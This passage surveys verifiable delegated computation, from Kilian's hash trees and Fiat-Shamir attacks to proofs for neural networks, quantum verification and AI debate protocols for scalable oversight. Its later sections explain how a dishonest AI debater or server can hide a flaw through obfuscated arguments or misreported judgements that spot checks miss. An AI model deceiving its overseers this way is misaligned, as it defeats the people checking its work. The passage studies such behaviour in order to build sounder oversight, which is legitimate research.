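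Kilian's solution uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The user and server exchange four messages:

1. The user chooses a hash function and sends its description.
2. The server writes the record and hashes its entries in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs and continues until only one string, the root, is left. It sends the root.
3. The user sends random coin tosses, which determine the places to read.
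4. The server sends the entries at those places, with the hashes that the user needs to recompute the root from them.

If the record has four entries a, b, c and d, the root is h(h(a, b), h(c, d)). To reveal c, the server sends c, d and h(a, b). The user then recomputes the root and compares it with the one from step 2. For a record with a trillion entries, the user needs about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, for each entry it reads, so 300 entries take less than 400 kilobytes.

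To change an entry after step 2, the server needs two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more inputs than hashes, so a server with unlimited time could cheat. But with a good 256-bit hash function, the best general method takes about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

### Removing the conversation

The user contributes only a hash function and some coin tosses to Kilian's protocol. In 1994 Silvio Micali used an idea that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 to let the server produce the coin tosses itself by hashing the root. The server can't choose convenient coin tosses, because any change to the record changes the root and therefore the hash. The whole proof is then one document that anyone can check at any time.

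However, the server can make many attempts in private. In Freivalds's test for matrix products, a wrong product passes twenty trials with a probability of about one in a million, which is good enough if the user chooses the random bits. If the bits come from a hash of the matrices, the server can keep changing its false product slightly, and will probably find one that passes after about a million attempts. Raising the number of trials to 128 remedies this, because the server would then need about 10^38 attempts. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, the test still takes only 38% of the work of computing the product.

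In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the Fiat-Shamir method secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as an oracle that answers each new query with fresh random bits. A real hash function is a short public program, and from 2001 on, theorists designed protocols that are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. Most engineers ignored these protocols because they were so artificial that, as the cryptographer Ran Canetti says in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

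### Short proofs from standard assumptions

Some researchers replaced the random oracle with "knowledge assumptions", which state that anyone who produces a certain kind of output must have computed it in a particular way. Kalai regards these as very strong too. She and others wanted to rely only on standard assumptions, such as the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving a large system of linear equations when each has a small random error added to it.

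They started from a 1999 method by Ingrid Biehl, Bernd Meyer and Susanne Wetzel, in which a single server plays all the provers in a proof designed for several provers who can't talk to one another. The user encrypts each prover's question under a different key. The encryption scheme allows calculation on encrypted data, so the server can compute the answers without seeing the questions. This seems to prevent the answer to one question from depending on another question.

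A simple game shows why this isn't enough. The user sends one random bit to each of two provers, and each replies with a bit. The replies must differ if both provers received a 1, and must match otherwise. Provers who can't communicate win at most three times in four. Someone who sees both questions can always win by tossing a coin to choose the first reply and then choosing the second to fit. Each reply is still a fair coin toss on its own, so it reveals nothing about the other prover's question. Encryption stops the server from leaking one question through the answer to another, but it doesn't necessarily prevent coordinated answers like these. Kalai reports that the 1999 method is insecure in general for this reason.

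In 2013 and 2014 Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum constructed proofs for all polynomial-time computations that remain sound even if the provers coordinate in this way. Combining these proofs with the encryption gives a protocol with one message in each direction, but only the user who holds the keys can check the answer. In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin removed that restriction by applying the Fiat-Shamir method with a specially designed hash function.

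| Method | Messages | Who can check the proof | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian | Four | The user who sent the coin tosses | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Micali | One | Anyone | The hash function behaves like a random oracle |
| Kalai, Raz and Rothblum | Two | The user who holds the keys | Learning with errors is hard |
| Choudhuri, Jain and Jin | One, after a setup | Anyone | Learning with errors is hard |

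For theorists, this largely solved the problem of delegating polynomial-time computations. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains that hash functions with such guarantees are often too slow in practice, and that nearly all deployed systems use ordinary ones and assume that the proof in the random oracle model carries over.

### A program that predicts its own challenges

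In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a proof system in commercial use, which applies the Fiat-Shamir method to a version of the GKR protocol. Their attack works with any hash function. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use similar systems to check computations by outside servers.

Arnon and Yogev illustrate the principle with a deliberately flawed protocol. The server claims to know a secret input on which a given program outputs "correct". It first commits to the secret input, and the user then sends a random string. The user accepts if the program outputs either "correct" or that string. The second option is harmless when the user sends the string live, because the server would have to guess it in advance. The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the random string with a hash of the program's fingerprint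 and the server's commitment, so the server can write a program that computes this hash and outputs it. The program needs its own fingerprint to do this, and the server supplies it as part of the secret input.

The GKR protocol contains no such loophole, but its user checks the computation only at random points. Khovratovich and colleagues found a program that calculates these points and sets its internal values so that the checks pass there even though the claimed output is false. They also showed how to hide this program inside a useful one. For example, a program for grading homework could still grade every assignment correctly while letting a student "prove" that wrong answers had received full marks.

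Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. Justin Thaler, who worked on early implementations of the GKR protocol, told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about ordinary programming errors in the short term. Eylon Yogev thought criminals could use the attack to steal money, and Canetti pointed out that malicious code is easy to overlook in a complicated program.

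This attack poses little risk to a user who delegates a short program of their own, because the server can't insert anything into the program. The risk is far greater for a blockchain that accepts programs from strangers.

### Repairs and their standing in 2026

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only programs too simple to compute the hash function. Polyhedra, the company behind the system, quickly released a patch along these lines. Arnon and Yogev consider the restriction highly impractical, because designers make hash functions simple and build proof systems for large programs.

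Their own repair makes the random challenges hard to compute but easy to check. The server hashes its messages to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the solution along with the messages to get the challenge. The puzzle must take more steps to solve than the program under test has gates, so the program can't solve it. The user only checks the solution. Their security proof uses a model in which the program can also consult the random oracle and the known attacks on the usual method work. But the proof covers only three-message protocols, and the GKR protocol has many more messages. An attack that exploits the inner workings of a particular hash function could also still succeed.

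Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack beyond the GKR protocol to systems that run a program to generate the list of equations the server has to satisfy. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if an attacker controls that program. Fenzi also proves that this weakness can be removed simply by having the server derive the first challenge from the finished equations instead of from the program that generates them.

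Work within the random oracle model continues. *On the Fiat-Shamir Security of FIOP-based Succinct Arguments* closes a gap in the security proof for a popular way of building short arguments. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, also states its guarantees in this model, but much of the document concerns mundane mistakes, such as leaving part of the claim out of the hash.

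The three-gate circuit from the account of the GKR protocol shows what such an omission can do. It computes 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, with arithmetic modulo 17. A server that claimed 15 passed every check until the last, which required the polynomial for the inputs to equal 10 at a certain point, where it actually equalled 11. If the server derives the challenges by hashing its own messages but not the inputs, it can afterwards change the first input from 1 to 15. The challenges stay the same, the polynomial now equals 10 at that point, and the user accepts that the new inputs give 15, although 15 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 42, which is 8 modulo 17.

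### What the server pays

Early work on implementations concentrated on the server, because the user's part was already fast. If the server computes its messages in the GKR protocol directly from their definition, a circuit with S gates takes about S³ steps, or 10^18 for a million gates. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler noticed that each gate contributes to only one term of the long sum in that definition. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), they reduced the work to on the order of S log S steps, or about 60 million for the same million gates.

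They also built a working system in which the user can read the data once, while uploading it, without keeping a copy. The user picks the random point for the final check in advance and updates a single value as each number is uploaded.

The server was still thousands of times slower than a program that produces no proof. Thaler and colleagues moved the work to graphics processors in 2012 and reduced the slowdown to a factor of 100 to 500. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) removed the factor log S for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. Its server took less than ten times as long as a program that only evaluates the circuit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because evaluating a circuit can take longer than running an ordinary program for the same task.

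Circuits translated from ordinary programs typically have irregular wiring, which still meant a lot of work for the user, who has to study it first. Thaler therefore designed a protocol for jobs that apply one computation to many pieces of data. The user studies the wiring for only one copy of the computation, however many pieces there are.

Nearly a decade later, *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 128 papers and found that the computing resources needed to produce proofs still limited most systems to small or specialized computations. The alternatives also have weaknesses. A user can send the same job to several servers and compare the results, but cloud servers often run the same hardware and software, so they may all make the same mistake. Special hardware inside the server can certify its software, but the user then has to trust the hardware.

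### Neural networks

Neural networks suit these methods better than most programs do, because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Thaler gives a protocol in which the server multiplies two n × n matrices by any method and then does only about n² extra steps, which are negligible when n is large.

Freivalds's test requires just as little work from the server, but the user has to receive the product. For a network with a hundred layers, the user might have to receive a hundred large tables of intermediate results. Thaler's protocol needs only a claim about one random point of each table, and the next round of the proof can justify that claim.

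The other steps in a network take more work to prove. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, for example, which no combination of additions and multiplications does exactly. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had been run correctly, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A graphics processor takes roughly a second to do such a run without a proof, so proving it still took hundreds of times longer.

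These proofs show only that the server ran the agreed network on the agreed input, not that the network's answer is true. Woodcock and colleagues draw the same distinction for programs in general, noting that a proof of faithful execution does not show whether the program does what its author intended.

### Why rounding makes proofs difficult

Neural networks compute with rounded decimal numbers, but the GKR protocol needs exact arithmetic in a finite field. The usual solution is to scale the numbers up, round them to whole numbers, and prove that the server did the rounded calculation correctly. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't directly establish how close the rounded result is to the exact one.

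If the user and server both round, each check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest server can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the server overstates a sum by 1 in the sum-check protocol. The values of its first polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to the false total, so it can add 1/2 to the honest polynomial everywhere. The error is then 1/2 at whatever point the user picks, and the next round reduces it to 1/4 in the same way. After twenty rounds the error is less than a millionth, and a user who tolerates errors of that size will accept. This attack fails in a finite field, where a value is either right or wrong and no error counts as small.

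Bitan and colleagues had already shown how to control such shrinking errors in the sum-check protocol, but left circuits as an open problem. In November 2026 Das and colleagues solved it. In their protocol, the honest server's claim y should be close to the exact output C(x), and two thresholds Δ₀ < Δ define what "close" means:

- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the user always accepts the honest server.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the user accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the server does.

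Between the thresholds there is no guarantee either way. The designer chooses Δ and ε, then works backwards from the inputs to find the tolerance for each check. The last tolerance only has to cover the user's own rounding. Each earlier tolerance must be large enough that an error above it almost certainly leaves an error above the next tolerance.

Merging two claims about a layer is also difficult. The GKR protocol has the user choose a random point on the line through the claims' two points. With real or complex numbers, this point may lie far from both, such as at 3 on the line through 1 and −1. A term that multiplies twenty such coordinates would then grow by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, and so would any error in it.

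Das and colleagues avoid this by keeping every point on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. Products of such numbers stay on the circle, so multiplying by them neither magnifies nor shrinks errors. The gates' labels also use numbers from the circle instead of zeros and ones. To merge two claims without changing either point, the user multiplies one claim by a random number from the circle, adds the other, and asks the server to justify the total.

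Given accurate enough gate values, the server needs on the order of S log S operations to compute its messages, as in the exact protocol of Cormode and colleagues. The user's work again grows in proportion to the input size times a factor that depends on the circuit's depth, the logarithm of its size and the length of the numbers.

The required precision is the main obstacle to using this for neural networks. The proof guarantees success if Δ₀ is smaller than Δ by a number of binary digits that grows roughly in proportion to the depth. For a circuit with 100 layers, a billion gates and ε = 1%, the main term in the bound is about 55,000 digits, ignoring constant factors, while networks usually run with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Much less precision may be enough in practice, but for now an honest server with ordinary precision has no guarantee that the user will accept its answer.

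### Servers that nobody can predict

A user who delegates work to a large quantum computer cannot check its output against a prediction, because nobody can compute that prediction on an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer generally needs 2^n numbers to describe the state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. That is about 10^15 numbers for 50 qubits and 10^90 for 300. In *Interactive Proofs for Quantum Computations*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (2017) quote a question by Umesh Vazirani that follows from this limit: is quantum mechanics a falsifiable theory?

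Some quantum results are easy to check, such as the factors that Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds for a large number. But most theorists believe that many problems in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time, have no certificates that an ordinary computer can check quickly. Factoring is also a poor test of early machines, because an ordinary computer can easily factor any number that a machine with 100 qubits could handle.

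Since BQP lies inside PSPACE, its problems have interactive proofs, but the known honest provers need far more power than a quantum computer has. In 2008, Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban found interactive proofs that a quantum computer could produce and that a user with an ordinary computer and a few qubits could check.

In their simpler protocol, the server only stores qubits. Before sending a qubit away, the user adds e test qubits, all set to 0, and scrambles the group with a secret random operation. To carry out a step of the computation, the user fetches the groups it needs, unscrambles them and measures the test qubits. If the server has tampered with a group, at least one of its test qubits will almost certainly read 1. The chance of missing a change is at most 2^−e, or about one in a million for e = 20. The user then performs the step, scrambles the qubits again and returns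 them.

This user does all the quantum operations and lacks only memory. In the second protocol, the server does the computing. The user sends encoded qubits at the start, and afterwards the two exchange only ordinary messages. The code lets the server operate on the qubits without knowing the secret key. Both protocols are sound even against a server with unlimited computing power.

The user can also hide the computation by having the server run a universal circuit, which takes the description of another circuit as part of its input. The server sees only scrambled qubits, so it learns neither the input nor the computation. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi independently developed another method for hidden computation in 2008, and Peter Drmota and colleagues demonstrated a small, checkable version of it in 2024. Their server stored its qubits in trapped ions, and the user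 only measured single particles of light.

### A user with no quantum equipment

In 2017, Aharonov and colleagues still listed whether the user needs any qubits as an open problem. Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) showed that the user needs none if learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers. Her protocol makes the server act as the user's measuring device.

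Such a device would be enough to check a quantum computation. One can measure a qubit in several ways, including the standard and Hadamard measurements. Each gives 0 or 1 and destroys the information that the others would have given. The server prepares a "history state", a large quantum state that combines all the stages of the computation. *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (2022) explains that the user can check the computation from the results of standard and Hadamard measurements on the qubits of this state. But a dishonest server could make up the results, so it must not know which measurement the user wants.

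Mahadev hides the choice in a pair of functions, f₀ and f₁, for each qubit. If the user wants a Hadamard measurement, every output y of one function is also an output of the other, so that f₀(x₀) = f₁(x₁) = y for some x₀ and x₁. For a standard measurement, the two functions have no outputs in common. The server can't tell these cases apart, and it can't find a matching x₀ and x₁. The user can do both with a secret key, called a trapdoor. They then proceed as follows:

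1. The user sends a pair of functions for each qubit.
2. The server applies f₀ where the qubit is 0 and f₁ where it is 1. Since a qubit can be in a combination of both, the server computes both at once. It measures only the output y and sends it, which commits it to a state.
3. The user tosses a coin to ask for either a test or the measurement results.
4. In a test, the server must send a bit b and an input x with f_b(x) = y, which the user checks. Otherwise, it measures what is left and sends the results, which the user decodes with the trapdoor.

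For a standard measurement, only one of the functions can produce y, and the user gets the result from which one it is. For a Hadamard measurement, the server sends a bit u and a string d. The user looks at the places where x₀ and x₁ differ, and flips u if d has a 1 in an odd number of them. Suppose x₀ = 0110 and x₁ = 1011, which differ in the first, second and fourth places. If the server sends u = 1 and d = 0100, d has a 1 in one of those places, so the user flips u and the result is 0. The server knows at most one of x₀ and x₁, so it can't predict or control the result its message will give.

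A server that always passes the test can almost never get a false claim accepted when the client does not run the test. According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a dishonest server escapes detection in a single run with probability at most 3/4, so its chance of escaping detection in 49 consecutive runs is below one in a million. The protocol must rely on a cryptographic assumption that holds against quantum computers, because the server could use Shor's algorithm to break a protocol based on the difficulty of factoring.

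The user's second message is only a random challenge, so a hash can replace it. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) does this and gives a protocol in which the server sends a single message after a setup. The security proof again treats the hash function as a random oracle. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (February 2026) addressed whether a standard assumption could replace the random oracle. An assumption is falsifiable if an attacker could refute it by winning a well-defined game; the hardness of learning with errors is one example. A separation of this kind rules out the usual way of proving security, which shows that any successful method of cheating would also win the game.

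## AI models as servers: debate and single-prover proofs, 2018 to 2026

For many tasks, only people can judge whether a neural network's answer is good. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI model writing a long legal contract. The contract is correct if a lawyer would approve every passage, but having a lawyer read all of it may cost too much, especially just to give the model one piece of feedback during training. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. It also arises when an answer depends on a huge collection of data, such as the web, and the user has time to look up only a few entries.

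Complexity theory treats such a task as a computation with an oracle. An ordinary program chooses the questions and processes the answers, which come from the lawyer or the database. The user can also consult the oracle, but wants to do so far less often than the full computation would.

### Why judgements can't be turned into polynomials

The sum-check protocol ends with the user computing a polynomial at a random point, such as g(5, 3) in the earlier example. Suppose g(x, y) now depends on a lawyer's opinion of the passage whose number has the binary digits x and y. The lawyer can give an opinion on passage (0, 1) or (1, 1), but there is no passage (5, 3).

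There is a polynomial that matches all the lawyer's answers. For questions of m bits, its value at a point r is the sum of O(b) · χ(r, b) over all 2^m questions b, where O(b) is the answer, 0 or 1, and χ is the weight from the GKR protocol. In a large field, the weights at a random point are almost certainly all nonzero, so the value depends on every answer. If questions are 40 bits long, the user would need about a trillion answers from the lawyer to compute the value. Without them, the user can't tell whether the server's stated value is right.

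No other protocol can avoid this problem for every oracle. Suppose an honest server truthfully claims that the oracle answers no to all 2^m questions. It must be able to convince a user who asks the oracle only a few of them. If one randomly chosen answer were yes instead, a dishonest server could send the same messages, and the user would accept about as often because they are very unlikely to ask the one question that exposes the lie. Such claims belong to coNP, since a single yes refutes them. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) restates the known result that even coNP has no interactive proofs relative to a random oracle. IP = PSPACE therefore fails for almost every oracle, not only the one that Fortnow and Sipser found.

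### Two servers that disagree

A second server removes this difficulty if at least one of the two is honest. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied this arrangement under the name refereed delegation. The user gives both servers the same program and input, and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the user searches for a step that they dispute:

1. Both servers send a hash of the program's memory state at the halfway point.
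2. If the hashes match, there is a disputed step in the second half. If they differ, there is one in the first half.
3. The user repeats this with the disputed half until a single step is left. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
4. The user carries out that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. With a hash tree like Kilian's, the servers only have to show the user the few memory entries that the disputed step uses. If that step is a question to the oracle, the user asks the oracle that one question, so the method works with any oracle.

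The theory of competing provers dates to 1981, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied it to AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In their proposal, two models defend opposite answers, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides between them.

In the idealized version, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Suppose one debater claims that the player to move can win a Hex position, and the other denies it. They play the game out, and the judge only has to check who won. The debater who is right has a winning strategy, so it can always win. If checking who won requires an oracle, the judge queries it only about the final position. The result therefore holds relative to every oracle, whereas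 IP = PSPACE does not.

Real models can't play Hex perfectly, so in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computation. In their protocols, the model that defends the right answer needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The lawyer checking a contract would see a small, fixed number of sentences. The researchers also extended the results to judges whose answers are partly random, and formalized the main theorem for this case in the proof checker Lean.

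The drawback is that a model must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A model that writes software, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. This would take less work if the models could split a claim into parts and expand only the parts in dispute.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

This method has a weakness that Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each. Both models can use fast tests to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest model claims that it is prime anyway. It divides the possible factors of up to 300 digits into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest model knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If it guesses,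 the chosen range is divided into ten again, and so on. It has to pick a range that contains a factor about 300 times in a row, with a chance of about 2 in 10^300.

In refereed delegation, the honest server has its own record of every step, so it can always find where the other server's record differs. A debater has no such record if its opponent chooses how to split the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

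Their remedy gives the two models different jobs. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator only has to say how likely it is to be true. They then proceed as follows:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong.
4. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

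In each round, the prover may also say that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low. It gains points if the probabilities for the subclaims support this, and loses points if they support the opposite. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the subclaims' probabilities.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one and will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to one point, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw to avoid losing.

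Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's undeserved gains below any chosen level η. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

An honest prover also needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the published studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument is 4-stable. A proof with a hundred indispensable steps is only 100-stable, and the estimator can defeat it by assigning each step a small probability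 of being wrong. The protocol then rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one but excludes much of mathematics.

Even stable arguments require a lot of computation when they have many levels. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels below the main claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, this is about one in four million. Since η must be smaller than this reward, the factor 1/η² in the estimator's work exceeds 10^13. The original main theorem contained an error caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

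### Does a useful proof have to relativize?

In June 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving then worked, proposed as a heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Its reason was that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit, let alone extend that circuit to the elements of a finite field. The team allowed for exceptions where something stronger than a person can do the checking.

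Those exceptions cover many cases. Chen and colleagues mention work by Noga Amit, Goldwasser and others on models that prove their own answers, but that work deals with computations that already have interactive proofs. Proofs that don't relativize can also show that a server ran a given network or that a program meets a mathematical specification. The heuristic is too strict for AI safety as a whole, but it is hard to avoid for the contract.

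Requiring a proof to work with every oracle may still be too strict. The argument about the oracle that always answers no changes one answer and keeps all the others the same. This is possible with a random oracle, but a lawyer who objects to one clause will probably object to similar clauses too. A protocol could exploit such regularities if someone could state them precisely. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of finding proofs for oracles that a machine-learning model could learn.

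They also question debate itself, which requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already acknowledged that debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Defenders of debate expect training to produce the truthful model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover that knows the answers and can give stable arguments answers almost all questions correctly once training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither model can gain much by changing its strategy.

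But someone then has to show that training reached that point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this as the first of four claims that a developer must defend. The others concern the error rate at equilibrium, whether that rate stays low after release, and whether the remaining errors could cause unacceptable harm. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally able, but the copies may share the same mistakes, and a debate can't expose an error that neither side notices. The objection is therefore largely right, because a user who relies on debate must still trust the training that set the models against each other, even without having to trust either model.

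### One false answer among thousands

Chen and colleagues wanted a protocol with only one server, so they had to work around a theorem from *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), where ROM stands for the random oracle model. The theorem states that for some computations that take t steps and may query a random oracle at each step, no single-server protocol can make the user's number of oracle queries grow more slowly than t.

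For example, suppose a program asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. A dishonest server runs the honest server's program but reverses one randomly chosen answer. Its messages are exactly what an honest server would send if the oracle had given that answer. The user can detect the lie only by asking the oracle the same question, so a user who asks 200 of the questions has about a 2% chance of catching it.

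Cryptography doesn't help, because the dishonest server needs no more computing power than the honest one. Conversation between the user and the server doesn't help either. Barbara and colleagues also show that if the server claims to know a certificate that passes t tests by the oracle, its messages may have to be about as long as the certificate.

### Spot checks on 10,000 judgements

The odd-or-even program is an extreme case, because every answer affects its output. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the program recomputes them after each change.

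Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and passes if a lawyer would accept at least 9,000 of them. The lawyer would in fact accept 8,899, so the contract fails, and this verdict survives a change in any 100 judgements, or 1%. A server that claims the contract passes has to misreport at least 101 judgements. If the server has to settle on all its answers in advance, the user can pick passages at random, ask the lawyer about each, and compare:

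| Passages the lawyer reads | Share of the contract | Chance of missing all 101 false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 36% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.004% |
| 1,400 | 14% | less than one in a million |

The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the contract. In one of their protocols, Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 200 for ε = 1%. The same 200 checks would be just as effective for a document of ten million passages, provided its verdict also survives a 1% change.

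However, the user can't tell whether a verdict is robust. If the lawyer would accept 8,990 passages, the server only has to misreport ten, and 200 checks have about an 82% chance of missing all of them. A threshold rule is never robust for every contract, because some contracts lie close to the threshold. The user can still draw a weaker conclusion. If the server lists 9,000 passages as acceptable and the checks indicate that at most 1% of its answers are false, the lawyer would accept at least 8,900.

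Chen and colleagues start from an even harder example, a contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad clause changes the verdict, so the verdict on a contract with a single bad clause isn't robust at all. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. With five lawyers for each passage, the server would have to misreport three of 50,000 answers to hide a bad clause, and finding one of those three reliably would still take tens of thousands of checks. Redundancy protects against occasional human error, but it doesn't make a rule robust if a single clause can decide the outcome.

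### Holding the server to one record

As in Kilian's protocol, the server must fix a single record before the user picks any places to check. Here the record contains all the questions and answers, and the user also needs to know that it leads to the claimed result.

The simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues uses cryptography for this:

1. The server runs the computation, writes down every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over this record.
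2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a record with this root, that the program would ask exactly these questions given these answers, and that it would then reach the claimed result.
3. The user picks 2/ε random places in the record. The server reveals them, and the user puts those questions to the oracle.

This is an argument, but Chen and colleagues also give proofs that are sound against every server. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the user reads only a few places in a long record. The user is sure to catch a false claim only if the record differs in many places from every record that would support the claim. Robustness guarantees this difference, because a true record can't support a false result unless more than a fraction ε of its answers change.

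The user still has to get the entries from the server. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the user asks the oracle about each entry and uses the GKR protocol to check that the program would ask these questions. If some questions do depend on earlier answers, there may be several slightly false records of the early answers, each leading to different later questions, and the server could switch between these records depending on the user's choices.

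Checksums prevent this. Suppose at most one number in a list may be wrong. The server sends the sum of all the numbers and a second sum of each number multiplied by its position. Two different lists that each differ from the true one in at most one place can't share both sums. If their first sums match, the lists must differ in exactly two places by opposite amounts, and their second sums then differ because the positions do. In general, 2k such checksums are enough to identify one list among all those with at most k errors. For 10,000 judgements with up to 100 errors, 200 checksums are enough if each question and its answer fit into one number. The server sends the checksums at the start, and each later proof also shows that the record matches them.

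The table gives the main bounds, leaving out constant factors and most logarithmic ones. The program takes an input of length n and asks ℓ questions in d stages, and the questions in each stage may depend on the answers from earlier stages. D is the depth of the program's circuit. A false claim passes the first two protocols with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Setting | Sound against | User's questions to the oracle | User's time | Rounds |
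|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one stage | Every server | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, d stages | Every server | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, any number of stages | Servers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Servers with limited computing power | 1 | n | log n |

The first two protocols save the lawyer's time more than the user's. With ε at 1%, the term εℓ is 100 for 10,000 judgements and 100,000 for ten million, so the user's own calculations grow with the length of the task. A user can reduce this term by working with a smaller ε than the computation allows, but must then ask the lawyer more questions.

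### Oracles that are already polynomials

The last row of the table assumes that the oracle O is a polynomial of low degree and that the user can query it at any point of a finite field, which the lawyer couldn't offer. It doesn't require a robust computation. The server commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the ith question and F(i) is its answer. If all the answers are right, F(u) = O(G(u)) for every u. The user picks a random u, has the server reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle at G(u).

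Suppose the program looks up 10,000 entries in a database of about a trillion. The database needs 40-bit addresses, so its polynomial has degree 40, and F has degree about 400,000. If even one answer is false, F(u) and O(G(u)) agree for at most about 400,000 values of u. In a field of 2^128 elements, a single random question therefore fails to detect this with a probability of about 1 in 10^33.

A database can be extended to a polynomial in this way, but the polynomial's value at a random point depends on all trillion entries, so someone the user trusts has to compute it. The method suits a library that answers such queries for many users, but it doesn't help a user who can only look up ordinary entries.

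All four protocols also assume that the honest server can consult the oracle as often as it likes. If an AI model asked the lawyer 10,000 questions, delegation would save nothing, so the model would have to predict the answers instead. If each prediction is right with probability 99.9%, an honest model passes 200 checks only about 82% of the time, because the user rejects at the first mismatch. The user could tolerate a few mismatches and make more checks, but the theorems of Chen and colleagues don't cover this.

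The user must also have a description of the computation, such as "judge each passage and count". For many tasks people want to give AI models, nobody can write such a description. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Follow-up work in October and November 2026

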